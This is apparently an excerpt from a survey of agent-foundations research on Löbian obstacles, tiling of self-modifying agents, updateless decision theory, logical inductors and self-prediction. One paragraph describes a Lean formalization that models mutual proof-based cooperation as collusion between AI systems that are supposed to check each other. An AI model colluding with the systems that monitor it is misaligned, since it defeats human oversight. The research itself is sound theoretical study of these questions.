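A program on a real computer can search only for proofs up to some length, which might seem to remove the obstacle. Let □ₖφ mean that φ has a proof of at most k characters. For any particular k and φ, PA proves □ₖφ → φ. If φ has such a proof, PA proves φ. Otherwise, PA refutes □ₖφ by a finite check of every text of up to k characters.

But that check can be enormously longer than k characters, and an agent with a budget of k characters has to fit its own reasoning within that budget. A single argument covering every k would be much shorter, because applying it to a particular k adds only about as many characters as k has digits. In *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) shows that such an argument faces the same obstacle. Let p(k) be a claim about the number k. If T proves that □ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k, then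 T also proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

The proof follows Löb's, with a limit on the length of each step. It assumes that T can verify a proof in a reasonable number of characters.

1. Choose a function g(k) that grows faster than the number of digits of k but much more slowly than k. The diagonal lemma gives a formula S(k) equivalent to "if S(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)".
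2. Suppose S(k) has such a proof. T can verify that proof and combine it with the definition of S(k) to get a proof of p(k). For large k, all this takes fewer than k characters, so □ₖp(k), and by the assumption p(k) holds.
3. Line 2 is exactly what S(k) states. So T proves S(k) for all large k, in an argument of some fixed length.
4. Applying that argument to a particular k adds about as many characters as k has digits. For large k, the result is shorter than g(k), so S(k) has a proof of the required length.
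5. By line 2, p(k) holds.

Suppose p(k) is the claim that some action is safe for an agent with budget k. If T had one general proof that the successor's short proofs of this claim are correct, T would already prove the claim for every large k. The successor's proofs would be redundant, as in the version without limits.

### Programs that read each other's code

The same theorem helps when an agent can make a claim true by acting on a proof of it. Mihály Bárász, Patrick LaVictoire and others had studied programs that cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma if there is a proof, of any length, that the opponent will cooperate. Critch considers a limited version called FairBot, which searches only for proofs of at most k characters and defects if it finds none. Let p(k) be "FairBot with budget k cooperates with its copy". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k) is true, because FairBot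 will find a proof and cooperate. T can prove this for all k at once, so the theorem implies that the two copies cooperate whenever k is large enough.

Critch reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do. All of them either predicted defection, because each program seems to wait for the other, or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

An earlier kind of program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so adding a comment to one copy's code makes both defect. Critch proved a more robust result, that any two programs will cooperate with each other if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, provided that their proof-search budgets are large enough and increase suitably with the length of the opponent's code.

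*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formalizes these results in the proof assistant Lean. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines, and Lean checked every theorem. Critch had assumed that verifying a proof inside the theory takes a reasonable amount of work. Duclaux and colleagues prove a polynomial bound on that work for a specific version of PA and show that this bound is enough for the theorem. They treat mutual cooperation as a model of collusion between AI systems that should be checking each other.

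They also settle an open problem about FairBot's mirror image, a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other. In the formal system used here, the swap also turns every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite choices when they meet. Because FairBot never cooperates with a defector, FairBot defects and its mirror image cooperates, whatever budget they share.

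Their analysis also shows that Löb's theorem does not help with giving a short proof that a search has *failed*. Consider a program that looks for a proof of at most k characters that it will defect, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. If the search succeeded, the program would cooperate, and a sound theory would have proved something false. So the search fails and the program defects. If the theory could always prove within k characters that a failed search had failed, and which choice followed, there would be a proof of at most k characters that the program defects, and the search would have succeeded.

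This could make it hard to approve a successor with the rule "go ahead unless I find a proof of danger", because the parent may have to prove that the successor will find no such proof. How long the parent's proof must be is partly unknown. For each n, the theory can prove that none of its proofs of up to n characters ends in a contradiction. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the length of this proof must grow at least as fast as some fixed positive power of n. According to Duclaux and colleagues, nobody knows whether about n characters are enough, and the outcomes of several of their games depend on the answer.

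### Believing the logic from outside

Another proposal would make all these devices unnecessary. Anyone who acts on a theorem already assumes that the logic is sound, although the logic can't prove this. A chess program, for example, plays by its rules without containing the assumption that they are the real rules of chess. On this view, an agent can treat the soundness of its logic L as a belief about how L relates to the world, and keep that belief outside L. It can then rely on any proof in L, whoever produced it. Löb's theorem limits only what L proves, so it would no longer be an obstacle.

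Critics reply that if the belief doesn't affect what the agent does, the agent still has no grounds for approving a successor and is the same agent that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff started with. If the belief does affect what the agent does, the agent's decisions follow a stronger theory L′, which consists of L and the claim that L is sound. L′ can approve successors that act only on proofs in L, but it can't in general approve a successor that also uses the outside belief, as a copy of the agent would. Changing the belief to "L together with this very belief is sound" would cover the copy, but by Löb's theorem the resulting theory is inconsistent.

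An agent that delegates mathematics, for example to a faster machine that searches for proofs in L, needs to trust only the machine's proofs in L, not its other beliefs. A defender can't give the same answer for a successor that must approve successors of its own, because that decision relies on the outside belief as well as a proof in L. The chess program has the same limitation. It follows its rules without endorsing them, and it can't judge whether another program's rules are sound.

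The critics seem right that the proposal moves up only one level of the tower. Payor's example does use outside belief, but the designers hold it. They trust T and conclude that every program in the chain will take the chocolate, while each program only needs to find a proof about the next one.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study tiling for agents that maximize expected utility instead of proof-based agents, because of the difficulties with Löb's theorem. They credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically, but add that he did not show that such agents tile.

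## How much an agent can trust its own future reasoning

Proof-based agents can avoid the Löbian obstacle by justifying each successor separately. Researchers disagree about whether safe self-modification also requires general self-trust, and whether probabilities can provide this trust where proofs can't.

The case for general trust is based on Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's requirement that an agent reason about a smarter successor only in general terms. Researchers call this requirement the *Vingean principle*, after the writer Vernor Vinge. In a 2015 MIRI report, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares argue that the usual model of a rational agent as an expected utility maximizer does not reflect this principle.

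Other authors try to avoid the need for general trust. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) distinguishes permission to take one action from general permission to delegate actions to a second agent. Delegation becomes much easier if the second agent may only prove theorems, as when a machine searches for proofs on an agent's behalf. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, would let a system modify itself only if each modification comes with a proof. These rules are sensible where designers can enforce them. The hard case is a successor that acts on its own, using reasoning that its predecessor can't follow in advance.

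### The procrastination paradox

Too much self-trust also causes failures. Suppose someone has to press a button at least once, and any day will do. A different agent is in charge each day, and it presses the button unless it can prove that a later agent will. The agents' theory includes the principle that whatever it proves is true.

1. Today's agent considers tomorrow's. Tomorrow's agent will press the button unless it has a proof that a later agent will.
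2. If it has such a proof, the conclusion is true, so a later agent will press the button.
3. Either way, someone will press the button after today. Today's agent has now proved this, so it does nothing.
4. Every later agent reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

This is the *procrastination paradox*. By Löb's theorem, a theory that endorses all its own proofs is inconsistent, but the paradox also arises in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's endless chain of theories, in which each theory trusts only the next. If each day's agent uses the next theory in the chain, every agent still leaves the button to its successors. *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems, attributes this failure directly to the design's trust in itself. Today's theory is ω-inconsistent because it proves that someone will press the button on a later day, but also proves by calculation, for each particular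 day, that nobody presses it on that day.

In *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, Fallenstein (2013) reports that the theories in the original chain are consistent but unsound, and presents a repair developed with Paul Christiano. All the theories in the new chain are sound, but each proves only that the next is consistent. Consistency alone does not justify trusting a proof that someone will eventually press a button, so today's agent has no reason to wait, and it presses the button.

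Parametric polymorphism also avoids the paradox, because its agents have to prove that the task will be finished within κ steps. If κ is above 0, a successor's proof guarantees that someone presses the button in time. If κ is 0, there is no time left for a successor. The current agent can't rule out that κ is 0, so it presses the button itself.

A designer could also make the reward shrink with delay. If pressing the button on day n is worth 0.9ⁿ, waiting forever is worth nothing, and the best plan is to press it at once. But some goals don't fit this kind of reward. For example, someone who wants a civilization to last forever may think no fixed number of years is almost as good.

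### Why Löb's theorem fails for probabilities

In 2013, Stuart Armstrong examined what happens to Löb's theorem if we replace "the system proves φ" with "the system gives φ a high probability". If "high" means at least 0.9, the new theorem would be that the system proves φ whenever it proves "if φ has a probability of at least 0.9, then φ".

The falsehood ⊥ is a counterexample. If a system can prove that its probabilities for a sentence and its negation add up to 1, it can also prove that ⊥ has a probability of about 0, and so refute "⊥ has a probability of at least 0.9". A false condition implies anything, so the system proves "if ⊥ has a probability of at least 0.9, then ⊥", but it doesn't prove ⊥.

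Under the reflection schema for probabilities, Löb's proof breaks down at the step from □φ to □□φ. A system can determine its own probabilities only to within an interval, so this step loses a little confidence. Suppose a sentence S is equivalent to "if S has probability at least 0.95, then φ". Because of the loss, we can show only that φ follows if S has probability at least, say, 0.951. We can make the gap between the two thresholds as small as we like but can't close it, so we can't prove S.

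Armstrong's result removes an obstacle to self-trust, but it gives an agent no reason to trust itself. The system can prove that ⊥ has a low probability simply because its probabilities are coherent, and a coherent system can still be wrong about which bridges are safe. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* therefore calls for a computable version of the theory and a worked-out self-modifying agent that uses it before the Löbian obstacle is declared resolved.

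### Whether everything provable has probability 1

In Cieśliński and colleagues' axioms for type-free probability, a proof of φ allows the system to conclude that φ has probability 1. The system thus endorses each theorem once it has proved it. We might hope that it could also endorse them all at once, by proving "whatever I prove has probability 1". This looks safer than the reflection principle □φ → φ, because in their system a sentence with probability 1 can be false. But Cieśliński and colleagues show that no consistent extension of the system proves it. They use a self-referential sentence, although ⊥ is enough:

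1. The system proves "not ⊥", so it proves that "not ⊥" has probability 1 and that ⊥ has probability 0.
2. By the general principle, if the system proves ⊥, then ⊥ has probability 1.
3. Lines 1 and 2 imply that the system does not prove ⊥. So the system has proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the system is inconsistent.

This is compatible with Armstrong's result, even though both arguments rely on the low probability of ⊥. Armstrong's conditional starts from "⊥ has a high probability", which the system can refute, so the conditional is harmless. The general principle starts from "the system proves ⊥", which a consistent system cannot refute. Probability therefore helps an agent that wants to rely on its later probabilities. But the program that deletes its proof about a bridge and keeps only the note "proved safe" still can't prove in general that claims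 with such a note have probability 1.

Cieśliński and colleagues leave open whether a consistent extension could prove that φ has probability 1 given that the system proves φ, whenever this condition has a probability above 0. Their own axioms seem to rule this out. In their system, a purely mathematical sentence has probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and "the system proves ⊥" is such a sentence. ⊥ has probability 0 given any condition with positive probability. A system with the conditional principle would therefore prove that "the system proves ⊥" has probability 0, and hence is false. It would again be proving its own consistency, so it could not be consistent.

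The argument depends on the system having no uncertainty about mathematics. A logical inductor is uncertain about mathematics and has a form of conditional self-trust.

### The self-trust theorem for logical inductors

Van Fraassen also proposed his principle of trust for later beliefs, under which one's current probability for φ, given that one's later probability for φ will be a, should be a. Cieśliński and colleagues note that this is unreasonable for people who expect to take a drug that will make them confident they can fly.

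Self-reference causes a problem for trust in one's future beliefs, as it does for trust in one's present beliefs, even when no drug will impair the agent's reasoning. Cieśliński and colleagues cite a proof by Campbell-Moore that even a version of the trust principle for ranges of later probabilities is inconsistent with their axioms.

Logical inductors satisfy a weaker principle. First, an inductor learns to make its current price for a sentence match the price it expects to set later. If the price today were 0.6 and the inductor expected an average of 0.8 next week, a trader could profit by buying shares today and selling them next week.

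The *self-trust theorem* adds a condition. Let f(n) be a day after day n, given by a suitable computable function. Let φₙ be a sentence and pₙ a probability that an efficient program can write down on day n. Then:

Eₙ(1(φₙ) × Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ)) ≳ pₙ × Eₙ(Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ))

Here Eₙ is the inductor's expectation on day n, and 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. The factor Ind is 0 when the later price is at most pₙ. Above pₙ, it rises steadily to 1 over a distance that shrinks as n grows. The sign ≳ means the left side is at least as large as the right side, apart from an error that shrinks to 0 as n grows.

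In words, the inductor's probability for φₙ, given that its later probability will be above pₙ, is at least about pₙ. For example, suppose an inductor now gives "the bridge will hold" a probability of 30%, and gives a 10% chance that its probability next year will be above 95%. The theorem then requires it to give at least about a 9.5% chance that both the bridge will hold and next year's probability will be above 95%.

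The theorem needs Ind to rise gradually. Suppose φₙ is equivalent to "the price of φₙ on day f(n) will be below 0.5". Conditional on the later price being exactly 0.5, φₙ is false, so the inductor should give it a probability near 0 rather than 0.5. The theorem allows this because Ind gives little weight to prices just above the threshold. The inductor can therefore trust its later prices in general and still distrust them on paradoxical sentences about those prices.

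An inductor can also learn to trust theories stronger than its own, which a tower of theories can't do. For example, if standard set theory is consistent, an inductor based on Peano Arithmetic comes to believe that no proof in set theory of up to f(n) symbols ends in a contradiction. If a theory is inconsistent, the inductor can learn to distrust it long before anyone could write out the contradiction. But it never becomes certain that a theory is consistent for proofs of every length, so this result doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem.

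None of this gives a date by which the inductor's trust is justified. Even when the error is small, the theorem may guarantee nothing about rare situations. If the error on some day is 0.01 and the inductor assigns only a 0.1% chance to the later price being high, the right side of the inequality is at most 0.001, which is less than the error, so the theorem requires nothing on that day. A designer might care most about such situations, for example an emergency in which a successor becomes confident that it should shut down a power plant.

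The theorem is also limited to beliefs. An agent could trust all its later beliefs and still expect its later choices to fit badly with its present ones.

### Updateless agents

Demski and colleagues say that one decision trusts another if the agent, when making the first, does not prefer to change how it will make the second. Their agents follow *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it is in.

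Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads. After seeing heads, an agent that considers only what it can still gain refuses to pay. Before the flip, the same agent would have wanted to rewire itself to pay, because a policy of paying on heads earns $45 on average. Its way of making decisions therefore doesn't tile. A UDT agent pays after seeing heads, so it has no need to rewire itself.

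Dai proposed two versions. Let u be the agent's utility and E its expectation before it has observed anything.

- *UDT 1.1* chooses a complete policy π, which lists a response to every possible observation. It picks the policy with the highest E(u | my policy is π).
- *UDT 1.0* chooses one response at a time. After observation o, it picks the action a with the highest E(u | I respond to o with a).

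For UDT 1.1, Demski and colleagues need only *Policy Fairness*, the assumption that utility depends on the agent's outward behavior and not on how the agent produces it. In their example, a robot can modify itself by changing its circuits with a soldering iron, or it can pretend to solder and then act as the modified robot would. By Policy Fairness, both policies have the same expected utility. The same is true of any other self-modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

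The proof is simple because UDT 1.1 needs almost no trust in its own future reasoning. It settles every choice in one enormous calculation, so it doesn't have to consider how it will decide later. Demski and colleagues point out that nobody could build a powerful agent this way.

UDT 1.0 is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate its choices. Suppose the agent must press a red or a green button. Someone then erases its memory of the choice, tells it this is the second time, and asks it to choose again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules throughout.

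If the agent treats its other choice as independent of this one and assigns probability q to choosing green there, green is worth 10q on average and red is worth 5(1 − q). Red therefore looks better when q is below 1/3.

| Probability that the other choice is green | Average payment for green | Average payment for red |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| 1/3 | $3.33 | $3.33 |
| 0.5 | $5.00 | $2.50 |
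| 0.9 | $9.00 | $0.50 |

An agent that starts with q = 0.2 presses red both times and gets $5. UDT 1.1 compares whole policies and chooses green twice. UDT 1.0 would also choose green if the two situations looked exactly alike, because it would then give the same response in both.

Suppose that, while pressing green the first time, the agent could rewire itself to press green the second time too. This is worth $10, more than any option in the table, so even an agent with q = 0.9 would prefer it. UDT 1.0 therefore doesn't tile without a further assumption.

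Demski and colleagues' second theorem adds to Policy Fairness an assumption called *Policy Coordination*, which says that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each action in that policy must look at least as good to the agent as the action it would actually take. Under both assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. If it did, a policy of only pretending to make the change would be just as good overall, so by Policy Coordination each of that policy's actions would look at least as good to the agent as the real change. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying too, because the agent's trust comes from a "bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good".

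### Valuing a choice before making it

Their third theorem, also about UDT 1.0, requires the agent to reason about how it makes decisions. It has five assumptions:

- *Limited Self-Modification*: a self-modifying action changes exactly one response, to some other observation, and the new response is not itself a self-modification.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness*: modifying oneself is worth the same as pretending to do so, given that one's policy already contains the new response.
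- *Faith in Joint Argmax*: consider the pair of responses to two observations that the agent rates highest. Its expected utility given "my other response will be the one from the best pair" is at least as high as if it knew which response that was.
- *Action Coordination*: the agent is certain that its best response to the other observation, considered alone, is also the one from the best pair.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*: the agent is certain that it will choose whichever action has the highest expected utility, though it needn't know which action that is.

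The proof compares an arbitrary self-modification with the best ordinary action.

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, the modification is worth the same as pretending to make it, given that the agent will respond to the other observation in the new way.
2. This can't be worth more than the best pair of responses in which the agent doesn't modify itself now.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent expects at least that much if it knows only that its other response will be the one from the best pair.
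4. By Action Coordination, that response is also the best one considered alone.
5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent is already certain that it will choose that response. So some ordinary action is worth at least as much as the modification.

This result respects the Vingean principle, because the agent trusts its other choice without knowing what that choice will be. But the result depends heavily on Faith in Joint Argmax. In the button example, this and the other assumptions hold only if the agent values pressing green at the full $10 before it has worked out its other choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and call the assumption "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle". Overestimating the move's value would also satisfy the assumption.

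They name two further weaknesses. The agent has to form expectations about its own expectations, which requires something like Christiano and coauthors' self-referential probabilities, and no program can compute those. The limits on self-modification are also severe. Demski and colleagues expect that future theorems can relax them, but not completely for agents that learn from experience. An agent will never have seen all the consequences of a permanent change, so it can't fully learn whether the change was good.

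### Why tiling for logical inductors remains partial

Logical induction is a natural replacement for the unrealistic parts of these theorems, since inductors are computable and learn about their own beliefs. But UDT relies on the agent's initial beliefs, and an inductor's initial prices can be almost arbitrary. An updateless inductor would therefore have to use its later calculations without giving up its earlier commitments.

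Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own calculations as it should treat practice flips in a variant of the coin example, but they don't yet know how to achieve this. In the variant, the coin has an unknown bias, and the predictor shows the agent some practice flips before the real one. If the predictor pays according to what the agent would do after seeing the same practice flips, the agent should learn from them and pay the $10 only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over all the practice flips the agent could have seen, the agent should ignore them.

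The length of observations is also a problem. A UDT agent needs a probability for each observation it might make, and for an agent that learns by thinking, an observation has to include everything it currently believes. But a sentence listing all of an inductor's prices for the day is far longer than any sentence the inductor prices that day. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that deals with this. Demski and colleagues conjecture that it will support a tiling theorem if its beliefs about very long sentences also meet further coherence conditions.

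An early theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, an ordinary inductor comes to trust its own future actions at least as much as those of any efficient program whose actions don't depend on the inductor's prices. But this holds only for a fixed number of steps. It also covers only programs whose actions the inductor can work out in full, so it doesn't help with a successor of similar ability.

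The limit on steps matters because small doubts add up. Suppose reaching an island takes 1,000 strokes, and a swimmer is 99.9% sure of continuing after each one. If the doubts are independent, the chance of arriving is about 37%, and the swimmer may reasonably stay on shore. An inductor's uncertainty about its later choices shrinks with time, but longer plans depend on more of those choices.

*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* avoids long chains by looking only one step ahead. At each step, its agent chooses an action and a successor. The argument assumes that the agent values "I take an action" exactly as much as the action it will actually take. This assumption can fail, for example, when an agent keeps losing at Matching Pennies to a perfect predictor. If the agent evaluates each action while holding the predictor's choice fixed, it may value both heads and tails at 1/2 but "I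 take an action" at 0.

The agent must also be able to compute what any rival program would do next, so that it can copy the rival's action without changing its own code. Suppose the environment rewards a dance that the agent only half remembers, and another program contains all the steps. If the agent can't compute that program's next step, it may do better by turning itself into the program.

The proof needs certain equalities to hold exactly, but inductors satisfy them only in the limit. It also assumes that the agent trusts its later expectations under a condition, which the post says is false in general. The author defended this assumption for conditions that the later agent will already have settled, but became less confident of it during the discussion. The proof also fails if the agent sometimes explores by trying actions at random, because the later agent then doesn't always take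 the best action. But without exploration, the agent's estimates for actions it doesn't take become unreliable.

Demski is still looking for a stronger theorem, and reports in *coherent care* that it has been difficult to narrow many ideas down to an achievable next step. Meanwhile, *Tiling Without Omniscience* tries to weaken Faith in Joint Argmax directly. It first shows that errors don't grow as they pass through Demski and colleagues' proof. If the agent undervalues its unforeseen choice by at most ε, it prefers a self-modification by at most ε. It then argues that a learning agent's errors average out to 0 over time, under any one of three sets of further conditions:

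- The agent's response in one situation carries no information about its response in another, and one action is best whatever the other response is.
- The action that the agent actually takes is best whatever the other response is.
- The agent keeps trying every pair of responses forever, but less and less often.

Only exploration covers the button example, because which button is better depends on the other choice. Exploration is dangerous if one of the available actions is to open a floodgate. The proof lets the agent test the effects of a self-modification without carrying it out, but the agent must still explore other irreversible actions.

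An average error of 0 is also a weak guarantee. An agent could strongly prefer a harmful modification on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. By day 1,000,000, only seven such days would have occurred and the average error would be tiny, but the agent might have modified itself on day 1. Limited Self-Modification, which *Tiling Without Omniscience* keeps, would restrict the damage to one response, but a real agent that can rewrite its code doesn't have that protection.

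The argument also relies on coherence conditions that Demski and colleagues only conjecture are enough, and it assumes that the modified agent keeps using the same inductor. If a successor runs its own inductor, there are two sets of prices, and *Tiling Without Omniscience* leaves open how one agent should evaluate the other. The result therefore doesn't yet apply to an agent that builds a separate, more capable successor.

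## Whether an agent can predict its own choices

The tiling theorems for updateless agents assume that an agent has expectations about choices it has not made yet. The strictest way to avoid paradox here is to say that an agent deliberating about a choice can't have any beliefs about what it will choose, not even probabilities. Other people can still predict the choice, and so can the agent before it starts deliberating.

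### The ban on predicting one's present choice

The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi both defend a ban on agents assigning probabilities to their own choices. Levi explains in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) that they consider these probabilities useless because an agent compares its options by their consequences, not by how likely it is to choose each one.

Levi also argues from betting. Suppose Ann prefers tea to coffee, and someone offers her a bet that pays $10 if she orders tea.

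1. Ann can combine either drink with taking or refusing the bet, so she has four options.
2. At any price below $10, her best option is to take the bet and order tea. So she would pay any price up to $10.
3. If the price she would pay measures her belief, she is certain that she will order tea.
4. Someone who is certain of not ordering coffee can't regard coffee as an option. So tea is Ann's only option.
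5. The same argument removes every inferior option from every choice, so the principles of rational choice never have anything to rule out.

To avoid this conclusion, Levi denies that Ann should have such a probability. He doesn't claim that having one would be incoherent.

Line 3 is the doubtful step. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz objects that someone with any doubt about following through would hesitate to pay the full price. Levi replies that a person with this doubt lacks control over the choice and so isn't deliberating about it. But then Ann's price seems to measure her control over the bet, not her belief about what she will do.

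Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, points out problems with banning agents from assigning probabilities to their own choices while they deliberate. A diner choosing a wine can surely judge that ordering red wine is more likely than ordering a shot of petrol. Under the ban, the diner's probabilities would also have to vanish when deliberation starts and return when it ends, without any new evidence. The ban would also rule out probabilities for other events that the agent links to the choice. If a man is sure that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq on holiday, he can't assign a probability to her worrying while he decides. The same applies to his twin's choice if he expects the twin to choose as he does, and to a robot that faces its own copy.

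A milder version lets agents have probabilities for their own choices but not use them. Vavova, replying to Hájek, describes the view as a rule against taking predictions of one's choice into account. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers another weaker claim, that even someone with full information can't always predict a free agent that doesn't choose at random. Neither claim rules out a robot having beliefs about its copy.

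### The five-and-ten problem

Without any restriction, an agent's knowledge of itself can lead it to a bad choice. *Embedded Agency* illustrates this with an agent that can take either $5 or $10. The agent knows its own source code and that it gets whatever it takes. It searches for a proof that taking $5 leads to one amount and taking $10 leads to a smaller amount. It takes the $5 if it finds such a proof and the $10 otherwise.

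Such a proof can exist. Let φ be the sentence "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose φ is provable. If the search is long enough, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. The first half of φ is then true, because the agent gets the $5 it takes. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and a false condition implies anything.
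3. So if φ is provable, it is true. The agent's theory can verify this reasoning, so it proves □φ → φ.
4. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves φ.
5. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The same theorem makes Levine's two programs cooperate, because they also act on a proof of a statement that their action makes true. Here the result is harmful. More thinking doesn't help, because φ is true, but φ is a poor basis for predicting what would happen if the agent took the $10. *Embedded Agency* calls such a proof *spurious*.

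The agent above is biased because it takes the $10 only by default. It could instead search for any proof about the two amounts, starting with the shortest, and take the larger amount. This works in a world as simple as the example, but if the world's program is harder to analyze, the shortest proof can again be spurious.

Using probabilities doesn't automatically solve the problem either. If the agent is certain that it won't take the $10, its expected payment conditional on taking it is undefined, because calculating it means dividing by the probability of taking the $10, which is zero. Letting the agent allow for a hardware fault avoids dividing by zero but can make it misjudge its options. Suppose a robot almost always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Given that it turns right, it is probably broken, and a broken robot may do many harmful things.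 The robot would therefore judge turning right to be terrible even if the road on the right is better.

### Doing what one has proved one will not do

Another remedy, which researchers call *playing chicken with the universe*, is to have the agent do anything it proves it won't do. Before comparing the amounts, the agent looks for a proof of at most N characters that it won't take the $5, or that it won't take the $10. If it finds one, it immediately takes the amount it proved it wouldn't take.

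1. Suppose the theory had such a proof about the $10. The agent would take the $10, and the theory could verify this by calculation, so it would be inconsistent.
2. A consistent theory therefore has no proof of at most N characters that the agent won't take the $10.
3. The theory can easily prove that if the agent takes the $10, it gets $10. Together with "if it takes the $10, it gets $0", this proves that the agent doesn't take the $10.
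4. So if the agent's later search covers only proofs that are sufficiently shorter than N, it can't find the spurious one. The agent takes the $10.

If the theory is consistent, the agent never has to apply the rule. But the rule prevents the agent from using a short proof to find out in advance what it will do. Its designers face the same limit unless they use a longer proof or a stronger theory. For example, if opening a floodgate is one of the actions the rule covers, the agent's theory can't contain a short proof that the agent will leave the floodgate shut, so a parent agent with the same theory and the same limit on proofs couldn't approve the agent on that basis. If the theory is inconsistent, though, the agent might find a proof that it won't open the floodgate, and therefore open it.

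The rule enforces part of what Levi wanted, since the agent has to treat each option as possible until it acts. But the rule forbids only proofs, so the agent can still assign probabilities to its choices.

### Algorithms that consult a forecast of their own output

A logical inductor can assign probabilities to the choices of a deterministic agent, including one that consults it, because the output of a deterministic program is a mathematical fact. One of the inventors of logical induction has described several short algorithms that query an inductor each day about their own output.

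Suppose an algorithm chooses left or right every day. Left always wins, and right wins half the time. In the table, the "forecast" is the inductor's probability for that day, and ε is a small fixed number.

| Rule | Long-run behavior |
|---|---|
| 1. Go left if the forecast for left is below 1/2, otherwise right | An unpredictable mixture, with a forecast near 1/2 |
| 2. The same, with a threshold p instead of 1/2 | An unpredictable mixture, with a forecast near p |
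| 3. Choose the direction with the higher forecast of winning, given that choice | Possibly right every day |
| 4. Take any direction whose forecast is below ε, otherwise follow rule 3 | Left, except about ε of the time |
| 5. Take any direction whose forecast is below ε, otherwise choose each direction with its probability given a win | The same as rule 4 |

Rule 1 is the daily liar written as a program. It gives the algorithm a substitute for a coin flip. The algorithm may still go left many days in a row, but the inductor can't learn to predict when.

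Rule 3 can fail permanently. If the inductor gives left almost no chance of winning, the algorithm goes right, so no one ever sees what happens on the left and no trader can profit by correcting the estimate. Rule 4 fixes this with a probabilistic version of playing chicken. If the predicted probability of going left fell below ε, the algorithm would go left and make the prediction wrong. It therefore goes left often enough for the inductor to learn that left wins.

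Under Rule 5, the algorithm picks a direction according to its forecast of which way it went, given that it won. It never compares the two directions. If the forecast for left is p, the chance of winning is p + (1 − p)/2, so the probability of left given a win is 2p/(1 + p). At p = 1/2, this is 2/3. A good forecast has to match what the algorithm does, so p must equal 2p/(1 + p), which is possible only if p is 0 or 1. Exploration rules out 0, so the algorithm goes left as often as exploration allows.

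Under rules 4 and 5, the algorithm keeps making the worse choice about ε of the time. Letting ε shrink, for example to 1/n on day n, would make this less frequent, but a false belief about left could then survive forever on a sparse set of days, such as days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. A trader could keep the forecast for left just above ε on those days and lose only about 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + ... in total, so the algorithm would never explore on them. The algorithm can avoid this by exploring infinitely often on every easily computed set of days, while still exploring less and less overall.

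### The grain of truth problem

These algorithms learn about themselves from experience. An agent that plays against other learners has a further problem, because their behavior depends on what they expect the agent to do.

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who start with probabilities for each other's strategies and update them by Bayes' rule. In a repeated game, such players eventually play almost as in a Nash equilibrium if their initial beliefs contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that each player gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. This condition is hard to meet. Suppose the first player considers a list of strategies that the second might use. The second player's best strategy may not be on the list. If we add it, the first player's best strategy may change to one that the second player hasn't considered. Adding that one to the second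 player's list may change the second player's best strategy again, and so on.

Some short lists do work. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one such list contains the strategy "cooperate until day t, or until someone defects, and then defect forever" for each day t, plus the version with no final day. Whatever probabilities a player gives these strategies, one of them is a best reply. But this list solves the problem only for one known game. Since 1993, game theorists have proved several results that seemed to rule out a general solution.

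Wyeth and colleagues give a list that contains every strategy a machine can carry out with access to one shared reflective oracle.

1. Some machines may run forever without choosing an action. The oracle assigns the missing probability to actions, so every machine defines a complete strategy.
2. A machine with the oracle can also carry out a mixture of all these strategies, in which each has a positive weight. So the mixture is itself on the list.
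3. A player who expects the others to follow this mixture can use the oracle to find a best reply. That reply is on the list too.

Each player thus gives positive probability to players who reason as it does. The impossibility results don't apply, because one of them assumes that every randomized strategy on the list has a deterministic counterpart, also on the list, that always picks actions the randomized one is reasonably likely to take. The oracle's random answers allow strategies that have no such counterpart on the list.

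Wyeth and colleagues also cover players who know neither the game nor that they have opponents. Purely Bayesian players may consider exploration too dangerous and never learn enough, so the theorem assumes that players use *Thompson sampling*. Each player picks a possible environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, and then picks again. For any ε, the probability that a player's strategy is within ε of the best reply approaches 1 over time.

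The solution still requires all agents to share an oracle, which was the main objection to reflective oracles as a model of several agents. The objection is weaker for an agent that only has to predict itself, since it can use the same oracle to make its choice and to predict it.

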